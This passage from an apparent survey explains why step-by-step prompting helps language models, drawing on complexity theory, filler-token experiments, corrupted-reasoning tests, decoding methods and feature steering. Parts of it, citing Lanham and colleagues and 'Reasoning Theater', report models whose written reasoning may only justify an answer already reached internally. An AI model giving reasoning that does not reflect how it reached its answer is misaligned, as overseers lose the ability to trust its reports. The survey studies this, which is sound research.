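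To do this, the model needs to identify the next gate and locate its inputs. Li and colleagues put this information into the position encoding, the numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence. At each step, attention fetches the two input bits from earlier in the text, and the rest of the layer computes the gate's output. The program then appends that output as a token, and the next pass starts again from the first layer, so the circuit can be any depth.

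This construction separates latent ability from added computation unusually clearly. The position encodings, which are part of the weights, contain the whole circuit, so the weights hold the entire method and the tokens only add the computation needed to carry it out. The theorem is less realistic as a result, because each input length has its own set of weights. Merrill and Sabharwal use one transformer for all lengths, but their proof of what written tokens make possible assumes idealised attention, a rule that stops each position from attending to its own token, and a modified way of normalising numbers between layers.

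Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks, including composing rearrangements of five objects. They trained some models to give the answer directly and others to write each partial result first. A third group got the partial results as hints. During training, these models had to predict each partial result at the matching position in the input, but they never read the results back. This group is a useful control because the hints supply much of the same information as written steps without adding serial computation.

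On the five-object task, models that didn't write their steps mostly scored around 20%, the same as guessing a number from one to five. Only the models that wrote partial results did well. On another serial task, repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after division by a prime, one layer was enough for a model that wrote its steps. A model can add numbers and keep the remainder after division by seven in parallel. Shallow models did well on this task with hints alone when the lists were of moderate length, as the theory predicts, but writing the steps still helped on long lists.

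These experiments show that training can produce a model that uses written steps for serial computation. They don't show that a sentence in a prompt would make an existing model use steps this way, since the researchers designed the chains by hand and trained the models on them. Li and colleagues also tested the models artificially, giving each one the correct preceding tokens at each step and checking whether it predicted every next token, instead of letting it generate the whole chain itself. They regard this as slightly stricter than checking the final answer alone.

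### Dots instead of orders

If the model writes a dot after each swap instead of the new order, it still runs the same number of forward passes. But the dot is the same whatever order the cups are in, so it can't carry "B A C D E" back to the first layer. Later positions can attend to what the model computed at earlier ones, but each layer can use only the previous layer's output. In GPT-J, a result therefore passes through at most 28 layers before the answer, however many dots the model writes.

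Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, explain why adding dots keeps the model within TC0. The dots don't depend on earlier results, so they only make the input longer. Suppose a circuit of size n² can imitate the model on an input of length n. If the dots lengthen the input to n³, the circuit grows to (n³)² = n⁶, which is still a power of n, and its depth doesn't change. If the usual conjecture holds, no number of dots that grows as a power of n lets the model track the cups for every n.

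Dots can still help with problems that need many small computations at once. In the 3SUM problem, the model gets a list of numbers and must say whether any three of them add up to zero when each digit is added separately, without carrying. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because the last three give 0 in each place. An attention layer compares items in pairs, but 3SUM requires checking triples. With one dot for each pair, six in this example, the model can add a different pair at each dot, and the next layer can check whether a third number brings any of those sums to zero. Pfau and colleagues think that filler tokens probably do extend what a transformer can solve within TC0, but they haven't proved it, and their small models learned this method only from training examples designed for it.

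Dots therefore let a model do more computation in parallel, while written results let it do more steps in sequence. In the cups problem, extra passes help only if the tokens between them record something the model has computed. This answers the objection that if prompts worked by adding computation through extra passes, any text should help.

The same counting argument applies to prompts, because instructions and worked examples are also extra input tokens whose values are fixed before the model starts. If the same prompt is used for every list of n swaps, and its length is at most a power of n, a model that answers directly stays within TC0 whatever the prompt contains. If the conjecture holds, a prompt can therefore make the model solve long lists only by getting it to write intermediate tokens that depend on the list.

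### Long lists and real models

The impossibility results cover all weights, and so every way of training, but they only concern what happens as n grows without limit. If one round of merging took two layers, GPT-J's 28 layers could fit 14 rounds, enough for 2¹⁴ = 16,384 swaps. The theorems don't rule this out, even if training never produces such weights. A MultiArith problem takes only a few operations, so it would take experiments, not these theorems, to show that text-davinci-002 needed written steps to solve it.

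The possibility results apply to inputs of any length, but they show only that suitable weights exist, not that training on text produces them. "A power of n" can also be a very large number, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that so many passes through a large model are probably impractical. Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating such worst-case results to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field.

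Even so, the theorems refute the general claim that written reasoning can only reveal answers the model could have given directly. With fixed precision, the case in which two separate pairs of cups swap is a proven counterexample. With a growing number of bits, the claim holds only if TC0 is far more powerful than complexity theorists expect.

### What no prompt can make a given model do

An evaluator can change a model's input but can't choose the best possible weights, so the next question is how much a prompt can get a model with fixed weights to do.

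In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) construct a very small task that a given single-layer transformer can't do under any prompt. The task has two questions that end in the same token but have different answers. At that token, attention produces a weighted sum of contributions from the question and the prompt. The prompt's contribution points in the same direction for both questions, because the model computes attention to the prompt from the same final token. Wang and colleagues choose the questions and answers so that the first answer requires the prompt's contribution to point in one range of directions and the second requires a range that doesn't overlap. Making the prompt longer doesn't help, since no single direction lies in both ranges.

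Their proof covers soft prompts, which are lists of arbitrary numbers that an optimiser chooses, so it also covers prompts made of words. When they tested soft prompts on three such tasks, the error stopped falling once the prompt reached a certain length, while training the weights of the model's feed-forward part brought the error almost to zero. But the researchers tailored the task to one layer's weights, and for deeper models they prove limits only under extra conditions on the weights and the prompt.

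Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, give an example closer to how people think of prompting. They trained small networks to predict coin flips. Each training sequence came from a coin with a randomly drawn bias, so the best strategy is to estimate the bias from the flips so far. After h heads in m flips, the ideal predicted probability of heads is (h + 1)/(m + 2).

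A prompt here is a series of flips that the network reads first. A prompt of 19 heads and 79 tails makes the network predict heads with probability 20/100, which is right for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. One more head moves the prediction only to 21/101, or about 21%, so the network behaves almost as if it had been built for that coin.

Now suppose the target is an equal mixture of two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. After ten heads in a row, the correct prediction is almost exactly 80%, since the coin is almost certainly the second one. Without a prompt, the ideal network predicts 11/12, or 92%, because it still allows for coins that nearly always land heads. With a prompt of 49 heads and 49 tails, it predicts 60/110, or 55%. No series of flips can fix this, because flips that make both 20% and 80% plausible make 50% even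 more plausible. A prompt can select either coin alone, since the network learned each as a separate task, but no prompt can select the pair. Genewein and colleagues found that soft prompts also failed on this target, whereas changing the weights could succeed.

Genewein and colleagues name a second limit, for tasks that require behaviour unlike anything in training. A prompt works by giving the model evidence about which of its learned tasks it faces, so it can't select a task the model never learned. This supports the view that prompts reveal abilities and don't create them. But they admit that it's hard to say what counts as a new task for a large language model, because nobody has a list of the tasks in its training data and the model can already carry out sophisticated algorithms.

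### Short prompts, long prompts and the search for a good one

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) studies hard prompts, which consist of ordinary tokens. It defines a task as a finite set of questions and answers, and one prompt has to work for the whole set. The paper proves that for some sets of questions, no transformer can be steered to every possible set of answers with prompts of reasonable length. But if the answers have a maximum length, this is possible for almost any set of questions, using a transformer designed around them.

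Short prompts fail partly because there are too few of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 50,000¹⁰ prompts of ten tokens but 50,000²⁰ answers of twenty, so most of those answers can't be the model's most probable output under any ten-token prompt. A short prompt also loses influence as the answer gets longer, because it makes up a shrinking share of the text that attention averages over. A very long prompt leaves the question with so little influence that two questions of the same length that end in the same token get nearly the same answer. For at least some models, prompts whose length stays in proportion to the answer can avoid both problems. But all of these results concern extreme lengths, and they don't establish the length at which a real model's prompt becomes too long or too short.

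Yu and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer with greedy decoding. A proposed prompt is easy to check by running the model, but finding one may be very hard, because no known fast method solves NP-complete problems in every case, and most researchers believe none exists. A claim that a model fails under every prompt therefore generally needs a theoretical argument or a limit on the prompts it covers. However, the proof relies on transformers built to encode logic puzzles, and good prompts for ordinary models may be much easier to find, as "Let's think step by step" was.

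A related result concerns prompts that work only on the questions used to find them. If a prompt has more tokens than the task has questions, it may succeed by carrying the answers. Yu and colleagues derive a bound on how many questions are enough to rule this out. For prompts of up to six tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, about 58,000 questions are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the success rate on the test questions is within ten percentage points of the true rate. This is almost a hundred times the size of MultiArith. The number is large because the guarantee covers every possible prompt at once, including whichever one did best on the test. For a prompt chosen before the test, a few hundred questions are enough.

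### A model that a prompt can program

Other researchers have proved that prompting can have almost no limits, and both kinds of result are correct. Wang and colleagues themselves construct a transformer that can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions, to any chosen accuracy, when given the right soft prompt. They divide the inputs and outputs into a fine grid, which leaves a finite number of functions to cover. They build all of these functions into the transformer, and the prompt acts as an index that picks one.

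*Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu and colleagues, 2025) goes further, showing that one suitably built transformer can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. Yu and colleagues explain that this doesn't contradict their own theorem, because Qiu and colleagues choose the weights specifically to make the transformer a general-purpose computer. The prompt then serves as its program. Kolaitis and Sengupta list the result among those that allow unlimited written reasoning, so a prompt alone isn't enough here either.

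Under Harding and Sharadin's analysis, this machine could arguably do every computable task already, so the problem with the invented operation ★ extends to all of them. The same is true of an ordinary processor, yet nobody would say that a processor has a latent ability to play chess which the chess program reveals. The weights supply the ability to follow a program, the prompt supplies the program, and the written tokens carry it out. How much each contributes to a real model's success depends on what training has already put into the weights.

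## Experiments that replace the reasoning with other text

An experimenter can test how much a trained model gains from writing out its steps by replacing those steps with other text and asking for the answer again, with the same weights and question. If a row of dots helps as much as real steps, the content of the steps doesn't matter. If a wrong number in the steps leads to the wrong answer that follows from it, the model must be using that number.

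### Five texts between question and answer

The table illustrates Boman's five proposed conditions with the juggler problem, in which half of 16 balls are golf balls and half of the golf balls are blue.

| Condition | Text before the answer |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | None |
| The model's own working | Whatever the model writes |
| Correct working from outside | "Half of 16 is 8, so there are 8 golf balls." |
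| The same working with one error | "Half of 16 is 6, so there are 6 golf balls." |
| Irrelevant text of the same length | A row of dots |

The total gain from step-by-step prompting is the difference in accuracy between answering directly and answering after the model writes out its own working. Replacing that working with the same number of dots or other filler tokens gives the model as many extra positions but no information about the problem. Any improvement over a direct answer therefore doesn't depend on the meaning of the text.

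Replacing a model's reasoning with correct reasoning from another source shows how much accuracy the model loses through its own mistakes. If it succeeds with the supplied text but not with its own, it can use correct intermediate steps but doesn't reliably produce them. The supplied text must stop before the final answer, or the model can simply copy it.

The version with an error keeps the length, style and nearly all the words. A model that relies on the written reasoning should answer 3, while one that found the answer another way should still answer 4. A model that is only confused by the contradiction might answer anything, so the experimenter has to record which wrong answers appear as well as how many.

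A change of mode, in which reasoning-like text makes a model answer more carefully whatever the text contains, is harder to isolate. Dots can't test this because they don't resemble reasoning. Reasoning with an error in it does, but the error may itself make the answer worse. Careful reasoning about an unrelated problem would be a useful sixth condition.

Boman's paper contains no results, and each of the experiments below covers only some of these conditions, on different models and tasks.

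### Early experiments found no benefit from dots

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested an Anthropic assistant model with 175 billion weights on eight multiple-choice tests, letting it reason before choosing an option. Its reasoning averaged four sentences and raised accuracy on seven of the tests. The largest gain was on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, where accuracy rose from 28% to 43%.

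They then replaced the reasoning with groups of three dots, up to the length of the longest of 100 chains the model had written for the question. Accuracy didn't rise on any test, and it fell slightly on two. Rewording the reasoning left performance about the same. For this model, none of the gain from reasoning came from the extra length, and little of it came from the exact phrasing.

Two further experiments tested how much the model relied on its reasoning. In one, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In the other, they had a language model put a mistake into one sentence and let the assistant model continue from there. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. After the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the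 options, and chose 4.67%.

How much the model relied on its reasoning varied widely between tests. On three sets of school science questions, where the model scored between 82% and 96% without reasoning, the reasoning changed its final answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and the final choice often didn't emerge until the last two sentences of the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model may rely more on its reasoning when it can't do the task without it.

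If altering a model's reasoning changes its answer, the model used that reasoning, but the reasoning may not have improved its accuracy. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, cutting or corrupting the reasoning changed more answers than on any other test except AQuA, yet reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%.

Pfau and colleagues asked whether dots failed because transformers can't use them or because models hadn't learned to. They trained a small four-layer transformer with 34 million weights on the 3SUM problem, which is to find three numbers that add up to zero. The model reached 100% accuracy with dots but failed without them, even after five times as many training steps. It reached 94% with dots on a related task, counting pairs after undoing a shift in the digits.

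However, the model learned to use dots only when its training data also included written solutions that split the problem into independent parts. It didn't learn to use them from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they usually do in human reasoning. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, but left open whether larger ones might.

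### Filler that doubles a score

Some larger models do benefit. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) credit Ryan Greenblatt with overturning the earlier view in 2025 and 2026. In one of his experiments, 300 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 34% on questions that require chaining three facts.

Brauer and colleagues studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose publicly available weights let them also examine the models' internal states. Neither model had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing. The prompt contained an instruction to answer immediately and five solved examples that included filler, followed by the question, the filler and the word "Answer:". The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with filler.

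| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one fact and add a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54 → 72 | Not reported |
| Recall two facts and add them | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Recall a name and pick out a letter | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Solve a system of equations | See below | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

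The equations require no outside knowledge. In one problem, bec is 50, cad is twice bec minus 21, and the question asks for twice cad minus 29. The model has to compute 100, 79, 158 and finally 129, while ignoring irrelevant variables. Kimi K2 got an easier version, so its scores on this task aren't comparable with DeepSeek V3's. Every length of filler gave both models a statistically significant gain.

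DeepSeek V3 gained only slightly on two facts because counting filler changed answers in both directions. It turned 135 of the 1,500 answers from wrong to right, but turned others from right to wrong.

Dots, counting and the alphabet all worked about equally well. Scrambled numbers or letters gave about ten points less on the task with one fact, so the filler must not disrupt the model. Gains grew with the length of the filler up to a point, then levelled off and eventually shrank. Filler placed before the question gave no gain, as expected if the model works on the question at the filler positions, because a token can draw only on the tokens before it.

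Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the gain depends on a researcher inserting the filler. They asked Kimi K2.5, a successor that its developer had trained to reason in writing, to produce the filler itself. It followed the format in 927 of 1,300 attempts. In those attempts, accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% without filler to 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. When the researchers supplied the filler and blocked written reasoning, the model's accuracy rose from 31% to 46% on the equations and from 39% to 48% on two facts.

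A model can process supplied filler in a single forward pass along with the question, but it needs one pass per token to write filler itself. Both procedures add positions and produce similar gains, so the extra sequential passes seem to add little. This fits the proof that filler can't add serial depth.

Filler doesn't help every large model. Qwen 3 480B gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

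### What the dots contain

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to look for intermediate results at the filler positions. This technique takes the model's internal state at one layer and position and applies the operation that normally turns the last layer's state into probabilities for the next token. The most probable tokens roughly indicate what the state contains.

In the example above, the key intermediate result is 79, the value of cad. Across the equations that DeepSeek V3 solved correctly, this intermediate result was among the top two numbers at the filler positions 82% of the time. The next result, 158 in the example, was there 61% of the time. The starting value, 50 in the example, appeared only 2% of the time, although it was in the prompt. The readings therefore mostly show numbers that the model had computed rather than copied from the question. As a check, the researchers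 compared each reading with the values from a different problem, and the matches almost disappeared.

On the task with two facts, one atomic number appears early in the filler, the other later, and their sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, both atomic numbers were among the top two numbers in 55% of cases, compared with 34% when it answered correctly. The sum was among the top two in only 2% of wrong answers, compared with 22% of correct ones. The model had usually recalled the facts but failed to add them, so part of the ability was present even on questions it got wrong.

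The equations also show how filler differs from written working. Without filler, the intermediate results all appear at the answer position, with early steps in earlier layers and later steps in later ones. With dots, they appear in the same layer order but are spread across many positions. When DeepSeek V3 writes its working, each result appears just before the model writes it down. Dots therefore seem to give the computation behind a direct answer more positions to use, rather than replace written steps. Brauer and colleagues base the comparison on averages over 500 problems of one type and don't claim that the two processes use different algorithms.

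A readable value could still be a by-product that the model doesn't use to answer. To rule this out, the researchers ran DeepSeek V3 on two questions that asked for the same addition to different facts. As a model reads text, it stores numbers for each token that later tokens can draw on through attention. The researchers copied these numbers from one run into the other, at the filler positions only.

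With 100 dots, the transplant raised the other question's answer from about 96th to about 11th among the candidates for the next token, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. On the equations, the other answer rose from about 236th to 15th. The transplant changed the model's output in 35% of pairs but produced the other question's answer in only 6%. Most of the other changes produced a wrong answer.

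The effect also depended on which positions were transplanted. In a test with 53 filler positions, transplanting only the 12 where the first atomic number was readable produced 93% of the effect of transplanting all 53. Transplanting the remaining 41 had little effect and never produced the other answer.

These results show that the model uses what it computes at the filler positions. It may also rely on other information, since complete swaps were rare. The model can still read the original question directly from the answer position, which may be why the transplanted values often didn't determine its answer. The tasks were also chosen because their intermediate results are easy to name, and a logit lens could miss computation that doesn't correspond to a word or number.

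### Gains that don't come from work on the question

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, also from July 2026, reports less uniform results. It covers 13 models on two main tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and evaluating expressions with five to seven nested operations. Each prompt had ten solved examples, and the filler was the numbers from 1 to 100. The table shows accuracy in per cent for seven of the models.

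| Model | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 → 22.8 | 92.0 → 95.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

The paper's abstract mentions gains of up to 13 points. In the comparison across models, the largest gain from filler that the researchers supplied was 11.2 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 on nested arithmetic. Claude Opus 4.6 appears to gain 30 points, but its interface didn't let the researchers insert the filler. They asked the model to write it instead, and it reasoned in words in about 90% of its outputs. They discarded those outputs, and the remaining problems may have been easier than average.

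Kimi K2.5 gained 15 points from filler on Brauer and colleagues' equations but nothing on nested arithmetic. The effect of filler on a model's performance in one task therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect in another.

The type of filler also matters. The researchers tried 17 kinds on Qwen3-235B, including prime numbers, animal names and random tokens. On multiplication, the kinds that did the most harm without solved examples did best when the prompt included five or ten. With 100 filler tokens and two solved examples, 16 of the 17 kinds helped, and the average gain across all 17 was 1.6 points. With twenty examples, the average gain was only 0.1 points, and eight kinds did harm. If filler helped only by adding room for computation, every kind should help about equally.

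Some filler changes how the model responds. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on multiplication with ten solved examples and no filler. When the filler was a list of animals, fruits or colours, its score fell to almost zero because it produced long outputs instead of using the short answer format. The drop therefore does not show that the model lost the ability to multiply.

The result that fits worst with the idea that models use filler to work on the question comes from Qwen3-235B, on multiplication without solved examples. Adding a counting sequence as filler raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Accuracy was still 60.7% when the filler was blocked from attending to everything before it, including the question. The filler positions then had no information about which numbers to multiply, so the model couldn't have done any of the multiplication there. The remaining explanations for the gain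 are the side effects that the paper warns of, which are shifts in attention and in the positions of other tokens.

This result also weakens the control in which filler comes before the question. Such filler can't attend to the question, and it gave little or no gain in both studies. For Claude Opus 4.5 on multiplication, repeating the word "pause" added 8.9 points after the question and 1.6 before it. The blocked filler in Qwen3-235B couldn't attend to the question either, but it came between the question and the answer and still helped. The position of the filler can therefore matter for reasons other than work on the question.

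The transplants in DeepSeek V3 are better evidence of such work, because the transplanted material differed only in ways that depended on the question. Qwen3-235B also shows signs of it on another task, counting the variables in a piece of code. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the correct answer from the model's internal states at the filler positions. At layer 75, the classifier was right 70% of the time with animal names and 55% with Fibonacci numbers, compared with 20% for guessing. Animal names were also the more helpful filler. This suggests that filler can work through different mechanisms even in one model, though it doesn't prove that the model used the information in those states.

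### Changing what the model has written

*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* tests whether later steps use the values that a model has written down. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on long multiplication and on finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. Without writing out its working, the model began to struggle when both factors had three digits, and it failed completely on larger ones. With the working written out, it was almost perfect. Removing words such as "carry" and "digit" and keeping only the numbers and symbols made little difference.

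The researchers then replaced one number in the working and let the model continue. In 8,493 × 7, the first step gives 21, so the model writes 1 and carries 2. When they changed the carried 2 to a 4, the model answered 59,471, the result that a carry of 4 gives, instead of the correct 59,451. It used the altered carry even though the original factors were still available to correct it.

The model didn't always follow the change. While multiplying 7,967 by 1,000, it ignored an altered carry when giving the result, apparently because it had learned to copy a number when multiplying by one. Such shortcuts were the most common reason interventions on multiplication failed. A model can thus write a step it doesn't need, and an error in that step won't affect the answer.

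Because the training data contained this style of working, the experiment can't show that a prompt would get a model without that training to use written numbers in the same way. Lanham and colleagues' television example is weaker evidence for a general assistant model, since there the model continued from the altered percentage without special training.

According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana and colleagues, 2026) decoded a model's final answer from its internal states much earlier than a reader could have detected it in the text. In such cases, the later text may only present or justify an answer the model has already reached.

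Early decoding doesn't show that the whole chain was unnecessary, because the first sentences may have contained the difficult step. If the model already has the answer before any reasoning, a direct answer should usually be right too, so reasoning should improve accuracy little. Lanham and colleagues' results fit this. The model often settled on its answer early for the easy science questions, where reasoning added at most three points, but usually late for AQuA, where it added 15.

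### Dividing up the gain

How much of the gain comes from the content of the reasoning, and how much from extra computation, varies by model and task. In Lanham and colleagues' tests, extra positions gave their model no detectable benefit. Pfau and colleagues note that GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model than GPT-3, also gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks. The 61-point gain of text-davinci-002 on MultiArith therefore probably depended on the content of its reasoning, though none of these studies tested that model with dots.

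For some newer models, filler achieves a substantial share of the gain possible from written reasoning. DeepSeek V3 solved 31.1% of the equations directly, so no method could raise its score by more than 68.9 points. Dots raised it by 29.9 points, at least 43% of the most written reasoning could add. By the same calculation, counting gave Claude Opus 4.5 more than a third of its largest possible gain on multiplication. These figures include any side effects of the filler. They also describe filler used alone, and can't simply be subtracted from the gain with written reasoning, because a model that writes useful results may no longer need the extra room to compute.

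Written content matters most when a problem has more dependent steps than the model can complete in one pass, because filler can't replace it there. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* describes the gains from filler as small compared with those from written reasoning on the same problems. This description is more convincing for nested arithmetic, where most of the open-weight models gained nothing from filler, than for multiplication.

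A change of mode is the hardest part to measure. Lanham and colleagues mention that reasoning text might make a model imitate a more careful writer, but cite evidence against this from Wei and colleagues. Removing the mention of filler from Claude Opus 4.5's instructions made no difference on multiplication, so the model wasn't just following a hint to use it. If a careful style were enough, errors in the reasoning shouldn't affect the answer as often as they did on AQuA.

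But a change of mode could also work through the content of the reasoning. "Let's think step by step" may switch a model into writing useful steps, which then supply the numbers it needs for the answer. Replacing the text can test only whether the steps improve the answer. Testing whether the mode produces the steps requires inducing the same mode without the sentence, for example by steering the model's internal features.

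## Experiments that get the same gain without the prompt

If "Let's think step by step" only switches a model into writing useful steps, other triggers should have the same effect. Researchers have tested this by leaving the sentence out, putting false statements into worked examples, and making small changes inside the model. If the score still rises, the skill can't have come from the prompt, provided the replacement doesn't supply the skill itself. It therefore matters how much information each replacement carries.

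Such a gain can support two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the model was already disposed to reason, so a small nudge can make it write useful steps. The second, much stronger claim is that the model could already have answered correctly without writing the steps. Only an experiment in which the model answers immediately can support the second claim.

### Worked examples with false arithmetic

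The solved problems in Wei and colleagues' prompts could have taught the model how to solve the next one. In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) tested this by changing one part of the solutions at a time, mainly using PaLM-62B, a smaller version of Google's PaLM. In one problem, Shawn has five toys and gets two more from each parent. The solution is an explanation that this makes four more toys, followed by 5 + 4 = 9. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, in per cent.

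| Solutions in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (direct answer) | 10.1 |
| Correct | 27.4 |
| Greek letters in place of numbers | 25.7 |
| False equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7 | 24.4 |
| Words without equations | 21.5 |
| Equations without words | 10.0 |

Example solutions with false equations kept 83% of the gain from correct ones, so the model can't have learned its arithmetic from them. The form of the solutions mattered more, since equations without words gave no gain. In one question, a crocodile grows 8 inches in 4 years, and the model has to work out how much it grows in 13. The model wrote 8 × 13 = 104 after examples containing only equations, but after full solutions it first worked out that the crocodile grows 2 inches a year and then answered 26. The examples apparently showed the model how fully to write out its working, and the model did the arithmetic itself.

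This doesn't conflict with Lanham and colleagues' results, because the errors they studied were in the model's reasoning about the question, not in solutions to other problems.

False content reduced accuracy on another task, judging whether a sentence about a sportsperson is plausible. The correct solutions name the player's sport and the action's sport, and answer yes if the two match. Accuracy was 71.1% with direct answers, 93.7% with correct solutions and 46.0% with solutions that assigned actions to the wrong sport. That last score is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model seems to have learned something wrong from the examples. The false examples may have broken the matching rule itself, whereas a false sum leaves the method of a word problem intact. Worked examples can therefore teach a model something new as well as trigger abilities it already has, and both can happen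 in the same model.

### A different first word

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, removed the reasoning prompt and gave the model only "Q:", the question and "A:". They generated ten responses per question by starting from each of the ten most probable first tokens, rather than only the most probable one, and continuing greedily. Most of their models were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

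One GSM8K question asks for the price of 16 glasses when a glass costs $5 and every second one costs 60% of that. With greedy decoding, PaLM-2 Large answered $60. When decoding started from the tenth most probable first token instead, the response began "We can calculate", worked through the discount and reached the correct answer, $64.

A vote among the ten responses would have chosen $60, so the method needs another way to pick one. Wang and Zhou used the model's confidence in its final answer. They measured this as the difference in probability between the most likely and second most likely tokens, averaged over the answer's tokens. Confidence was 0.994 for the $64 answer and at most 0.058 for the $60 answers they show. For 88 of the first 100 GSM8K questions, the response with the highest confidence contained written reasoning.

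| Method on GSM8K | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no reasoning prompt | 9.9 | 34.8 |
| Ten ordinary samples and a vote, no reasoning prompt | 12.9 | 40.6 |
| Ten first tokens, most confident answer, no reasoning prompt | 25.1 | 63.2 |
| Step-by-step prompt, one response | 17.5 | 75.1 |

For PaLM-2 Large, changing the first token recovered 70% of the gain from the step-by-step prompt, though it required generating ten responses instead of one. This method scored 63.2%, close to the 67.8% of a version of the model that Google had trained on instructions and written reasoning.

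Choosing one of ten first tokens carries little more than three bits of information, and the model's own probabilities determine the choice. A method for solving word problems can't fit into three bits, so this is strong evidence that the disposition to reason was already in the weights. Ordinary sampling rarely brings it out because the model assigns such high probability to starting with an answer that the first token hardly varies. In Li and Liu's terms, the reasoning is in a tail under this prompt.

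The method works less well as problems get longer. When PaLM-2 Large had to say whether a coin was still heads up after two possible flips, accuracy rose from 70% to 94%. With three possible flips it rose only from 53% to 57%, and with four from 48% to 55%. The model wrote out the flips one by one but lost track of which side was up. Wang and Zhou found that correct reasoning appeared when a solution took one or two steps and became rare at three or more. They concluded that worked examples do teach the model on some of the harder artificial tasks, for instance by showing it how to record the current state after every step.

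*GCoT-Decoding* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to questions whose answers can be worded in many ways. It draws its ten starts from a wider range, using the first tokens ranked 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on along the Fibonacci sequence, up to 89. It also goes back to points where the model's confidence drops sharply and tries other continuations. Finally, it groups answers with similar meanings and picks the group with the highest total confidence.

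With Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 17.9% to 41.7% without a reasoning prompt, compared with 36.3% for Wang and Zhou's method. Wang and Zhou's method did better on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. Luo and colleagues also multiply each response's confidence by a factor that grows with the length of its reasoning. This favours responses with more written computation, so the gains can't be evidence that the computation was unnecessary.

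### One internal feature

*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* tests this more directly by changing the model's internal state. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. On 1,000 GSM8K training questions, they looked for the features whose activity differed most between direct and step-by-step prompts. They then increased these features one at a time and kept those that most improved the model's performance.

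In the main test, the prompt told the model to answer directly, without explanations. The researchers increased the chosen features only while the model was producing its first token. One feature was enough for each Llama model, while they used five for the Qwen models and ten for the Gemma models. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in per cent, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets.

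| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt with features increased | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 (17) | 73.3 (83) | 79.3 (234) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7 (12) | 88.8 (53) | 96.1 (268) |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7.9 (14) | 60.6 (357) | 59.7 (400) |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.5 (32) | 60.0 (141) | 61.1 (421) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4 (6) | 74.0 (243) | 78.1 (193) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2 (5) | 70.9 (101) | 92.7 (181) |

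The intervention produced most of the gain that step-by-step prompting gives in every model, and all of it in the smallest one, even though the prompts explicitly told the models to answer directly. The Qwen models reasoned despite a marker in their prompt that switches written reasoning off.

All six models wrote at least four times as much. Much of the text a step-by-step prompt produces seems unnecessary, since Llama 3.3 70B got 85% of the gain with a fifth of the tokens. But those 53 tokens are still enough to write down several intermediate results, so these scores don't show what the model could do without writing any.

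In a GSM8K example with Llama 3.1 8B, the most probable first tokens without the intervention were a dollar sign and numbers such as 16. With the intervention, "Let" became the most probable. Increasing the single feature had almost no effect if the researchers started even a few tokens later. This seems similar to Wang and Zhou's method, in which changing the first word changes the rest of the text. A simple way to test whether the feature does more than choose the first word would be to force the model to begin with "Let" and leave the feature alone.

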